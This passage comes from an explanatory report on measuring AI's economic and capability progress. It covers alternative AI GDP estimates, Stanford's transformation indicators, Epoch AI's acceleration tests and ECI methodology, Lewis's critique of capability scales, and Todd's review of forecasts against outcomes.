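These faults could hide some productivity gains. Economists debated a similar problem when productivity growth slowed after the mid-2000s, and some suspected that the statistics were missing the value of the internet. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) and Syverson (2017) concluded that the errors were real but too small to explain the slowdown.

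### An alternative measure of AI output

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), a Bank of Canada working paper, tries to measure what the national accounts leave out. It gives three main reasons why AI production barely shows in GDP: the spending is scattered across categories such as cloud computing and software, most of it is on inputs that are netted out of the final total, and prices fall almost as fast as output rises. Semiconductors followed the same pattern for decades, as computing power grew enormously while their share of GDP stayed fairly stable.

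An alternative method uses data centers' electricity consumption to estimate how many chips are running, and then what it would cost to rent them. By this method, US spending on AI computing was $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.

To adjust for quality, Korinek and McKelvey use the lowest price per token at a given level of benchmark performance. It fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens as a year earlier. They reduce this to a 16-fold gain because models' answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year. Spending grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, so the quality-adjusted output of running models grew by a factor of roughly 39 each year.

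"AI GDP" is calculated as if all AI activity took place on an island that buys its electricity and labor from the human economy. For 2025, it equals $110 billion of computing for training and research plus $164 billion of AI services, minus $23 billion for electricity and labor. The total is about $251 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. Adjusted for quality, AI GDP grew by about 2,600% a year.

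That growth rate depends heavily on treating benchmark performance as value. Suppose a firm needs only one document translated, and the price falls from $1 to 6 cents. The index counts each dollar as buying 16 times as much translation, but the firm has saved just 94 cents. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and usefulness is uncertain. They also had to assume that companies split their computing power about equally between running models and developing them.

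If the quality gains had passed fully into final output, they would have added 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025, which is more than the economy's average growth rate since 1947. Korinek and McKelvey offer these figures as an upper bound and don't claim that measurement errors are big enough today to change the headline statistics much. They expect the problem to become serious if AI begins to replace human labor widely, because its benefits would then no longer be limited by how much people can do with it.

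The index tracks prices within existing levels of performance, and a new level enters only the month after its launch. A model that can do something no earlier model could therefore adds nothing to the index when it is released. This limits the index as a measure of capability, since it mainly tracks how much cheaper existing abilities have become.

### Stanford's twelve indicators

Stanford's Digital Economy Lab looks for signs of a much larger change, one at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but far quicker. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) gives these readings for July 1, 2026:

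| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral (6) | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labor productivity and energy use; capital's share of the value added along the supply chain, for electronics and for the highest-scoring industry |
| Mild (4) | Real interest rates; growth in electricity generation; information processing equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets |
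| Strong (2) | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |

The lab finds no decisive evidence of transformation. For each indicator, it fits a trend to data up to 2019 and simulates how far the indicator could have deviated from that trend by chance since then. A reading above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild evidence, and one below the 20th as evidence against it.

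If nothing unusual were happening, about 20% of the indicators, or two or three of the twelve, would be mild or strong. Six are, but several of them overlap. The lab also centers its simulations on each indicator's level in 2010, so an indicator that was already rising in the 2010s is more likely to score as mild or strong. The lab describes both of the strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends, which fits decades of computerization at least as well as it fits recent AI.

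Growth in output and in the two kinds of productivity would most directly reflect firms getting more done, and all three indicators were neutral. Third-quarter data may have changed them slightly. BLS has since reported that workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since its records began in 1947, so capital's share probably remains high.

### How large a jump would count

Suppose AI cuts costs by 30% on 5% of the economy's tasks, and firms take five years to adopt it. The total gain of 1.5% would be more than twice what Acemoglu estimates for ten years, but it would add only 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. BLS revised its latest yearly figure by the same amount within a month. Flat national statistics are therefore very weak evidence against AI having an effect of this size, and somewhat stronger evidence against the claim that AI already does a large share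 of the country's work.

A rise in US productivity growth to 3% a year would be only weak evidence of AI's effect, because growth was about that high during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. A single quarter near 5% would be even weaker evidence. Recessions can also raise productivity for a while if most of the jobs lost have low output per hour.

Productivity growth of at least 4% a year for three years, without a recession, would be some evidence of an effect from AI. Productivity would end up about 5% higher than if growth had stayed at the current 2.3%, which is roughly what the formula gives for savings of 25% on a fifth of all tasks. The evidence would be stronger if productivity grew faster in the industries exposed to AI than in others, since a general boom wouldn't obviously favor them.

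Suppose such a run had a 10% chance of occurring by now if AI were highly capable and a 1% chance if it weren't. Someone who initially gave high capability a 50% chance should raise that to 91% if the run has occurred, but lower it only to 48% if it hasn't.

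## Has progress sped up since 2024? The measures compared

National statistics change too slowly to show whether AI has recently begun to improve faster. Test results can show it sooner, and several suggest that progress sped up during 2024. On METR's chart, for example, doubling times are shorter for recent models. The speedup is probably real for programming and mathematics, but its size, its starting date and whether it extends to other work are much less certain.

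### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looks for a change of pace in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to only the earlier models, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another model and repeated this. For the ECI, the first round used models released up to June 2024.

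On three of the measures, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. The best predictions came from a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. The test also slightly favors the pair of lines, because by 2026 the analysts already knew that reasoning models had mattered.

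WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their training on that kind of work. But it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed.

Epoch AI warns that the three measures showing acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both fields, and a program can check the answers, which suits reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

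The estimated size of the change depends on how analysts divide the data. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* divides it by date and finds that the best ECI score rose 1.9 times as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI also divides the data by type of model, and finds that scores rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others, or 2.3 times as fast. The comparison by date goes back to the end of 2021, but Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

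The starting date is unclear too. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the break in the ECI. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the start of METR's faster trend in February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in reasoning lie on it. Epoch AI dated the start of METR's faster trend to October. Reasoning models may have added to an acceleration already under way, or there may be too few models to date the change to within half a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, looked for a single breakpoint, but Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

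### How the ECI combines benchmarks

The ECI combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Few models have taken all of them, so the method has to compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model is expected to score 50% when C equals D.

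Suppose two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easy one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the easy one, which puts its capability 20 points above A's. It scores 27% on the hard one, which puts it 10 points below that benchmark's difficulty, so the hard benchmark is 30 points harder than the easy one. Model C takes only the hard one and scores 73%, which puts it 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty and 40 points above A, although A and C have no test in common.

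Real scores never fit this neatly, so a computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the results. Since November 2026, Epoch AI has done this with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each score. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures everything else against them.

A benchmark with a steep slope separates models sharply over a narrow range of capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but going from 20% to 80% takes an increase of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

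Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months, not far from METR's latest figure of 3.6 months.

### Lewis's argument that capability has no natural scale

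To say that capability is accelerating, we have to compare the size of a recent gain with that of an earlier one. This requires a scale on which every unit means the same amount, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists for AI. Measurements can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

The spacing of ECI scores comes from the S-shaped curve in the formula. On that curve, going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark takes twice as many ECI points as going from 50% to 60%. On a straight line, both gains would take the same number of points. Lewis points out that the Rosetta Stone paper tried a straight line with cut-off ends and found it fitted the data about as well, with an R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864 for the S-shaped curve.

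Time horizons are measured in real units, but Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. A child who is still learning multiplication might need weeks of study to solve a problem that a doctoral student solves in an hour, yet few people would call the doctoral student a thousand times better at mathematics. If Lewis is right, steady gains in a model's ability would produce exponential growth in its time horizon.

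In this invented example, a company releases a model every six months.

| Model | Time horizon | Gain in hours | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 hour | | |
| Second | 2 hours | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 4 hours | 2 | 1 |
| Fourth | 8 hours | 4 | 1 |
| Fifth | 16 hours | 8 | 1 |

On a chart with a logarithmic axis, these models form a straight line. On a linear axis, progress seems to speed up sharply, and the last release adds as much as all the earlier ones together. Among real models, METR's corrected horizons are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Lewis observes that if capability were proportional to horizon length, that one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

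Epoch AI's test used the logarithm, so steady doubling doesn't count as acceleration. It found that the doublings were coming faster. This could still be an artifact of the scale if some doublings take less extra ability than others. Nguyen and Fithian found that doublings between 2 and 30 minutes in METR's data took less. But the leading model had already passed 30 minutes by the end of 2024, so those easier doublings can't explain the fast growth in 2025.

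### Whether hours and dollars avoid the problem

One reply is that hours of human work and dollars matter in practice, whatever the true scale of capability is. Lewis partly agrees and considers money the least bad measure, because the price people will pay for a better model shows how much they value the improvement.

The reply works well for questions about thresholds. A firm that wants to hand over eight-hour jobs to models needs to know when they will reach an eight-hour horizon on that kind of work, and that date is the same whichever axis the chart uses.

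It works less well for rates of progress, because doubling the time horizon doesn't necessarily double the benefit. Lewis notes that time horizons rose from about one hour to about five, while the effect of AI on programmers in METR's trials went from a slowdown of about 20% to, at best, a speed-up of about 20%.

Measuring progress by time horizons or by revenue can also lead to different conclusions about whether it is accelerating. Growth in the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic slowed sharply after July 2026, while METR reported in November that time horizons were still doubling quickly.

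Measuring a trend in a practical unit doesn't make it last, either. A commenter on Lewis's essay points out that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue will equal the rest of the world's output in about three years. Growing tenfold a year for three more years would take that revenue from $81 billion to $81 trillion. At the rate since July, about 2.4 times a year, it would reach about $1.1 trillion.

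### How independent the measures are

Three measures that agree are less convincing if they share the same errors. For measures of equal quality, statisticians use this formula:

effective number of measures = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of measures and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Three measures count as three independent ones if their errors are unrelated, but as only about 1.15 if the correlation is 0.8.

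Nobody has calculated the correlation for Epoch AI's measures, but it is probably high. The mathematics index consists largely of benchmarks that also feed into the ECI. METR's tasks are mostly private, so they probably share few questions with the ECI, but the subject matter overlaps, and companies that train models heavily on code will raise their scores on both.

The same few models also drive every series. Ten of the 13 models that have set records on the ECI since September 2024 came from OpenAI. The record rose at about 18 points a year between October 2025 and June 2026, compared with about 13 over the previous 13 months. This apparent second acceleration is similar to the factor of 1.4 that METR found with models from all developers, but most of it disappears when the period is extended to early August. No model released by then beat June's record holder, Claude Fable 5, so including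 the extra weeks lowers the recent rate to about 15 points a year.

Lewis also suggests that the ECI and METR's chart may share a fault. Many new benchmarks from 2024 onward tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the new models were good at. These benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older benchmarks. METR's collection similarly combines very short tasks with longer ones, and Lewis argues that the longer ones separate models more sharply. Steady progress would then seem to speed up as models moved from the older or shorter tests to the newer or longer ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, would show no such change.

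Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The ECI's method estimates each benchmark's slope to correct for it, and newer benchmarks would have steeper slopes even if the correction worked perfectly. The WeirdML result fits both Lewis's explanation and Epoch AI's. A better test would run old and new models on one fixed set of tasks that vary widely in difficulty and include subjects beyond code and mathematics. Even if Lewis is right, the fault makes the older trend look too slow by comparison, which is no reason to expect the newer trend to end.

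A single score can also hide differences between skills. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI. Such an index could show one ability accelerating while another doesn't.

### Todd's scoring of forecasts

Forecasts partly avoid the problem of scale because their errors can be stated in months, which mean the same for every measure. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

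| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

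Models therefore passed Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks at least a year early. The time horizon reached its forecast level about eight months early, and revenue did so at least five months early. Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most people's, so most people's forecasts were further off.

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a problem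 of that level in September 2026.

Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Todd expected leading AI companies to have $225 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, which now looks too high. In a separate survey about 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The same forecasters were about right on RE-Bench but 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

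Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. The choice of scale also contributed, because Todd hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. This is consistent with the ECI's curve, on which the first two steps change the log-odds by 0.71 and 0.81 and the third by only 0.20.

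Cotra faced the same choice between trends when forecasting a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026. A horizon that started at about five hours and doubled every seven months would have reached about 16 hours. It would have reached 43 hours at the rate since 2024, and 54 at the rate in 2025 alone. Cotra later concluded that the most recent year would have been a better guide than the long-run trend. METR's November figure of 27 hours, measured on different tasks, lies between the 16-hour and 43-hour extrapolations.

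Todd's results show that forecasters underestimated several measures, but not which measures lead and which lag. FrontierMath may have beaten its forecast by more than revenue did because forecasters were more pessimistic about mathematics. To establish the order, researchers would have to compare when each measure changed pace. Test scores began rising faster in 2024, and the two companies' combined revenue was growing faster by early 2026, while productivity has shown no clear change so far. That order fits the idea that capability comes first, but it is a single episode, and Anthropic's growing share would have raised the growth rate of combined revenue anyway. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, but this doesn't show whether the effect will stay small or become large later.
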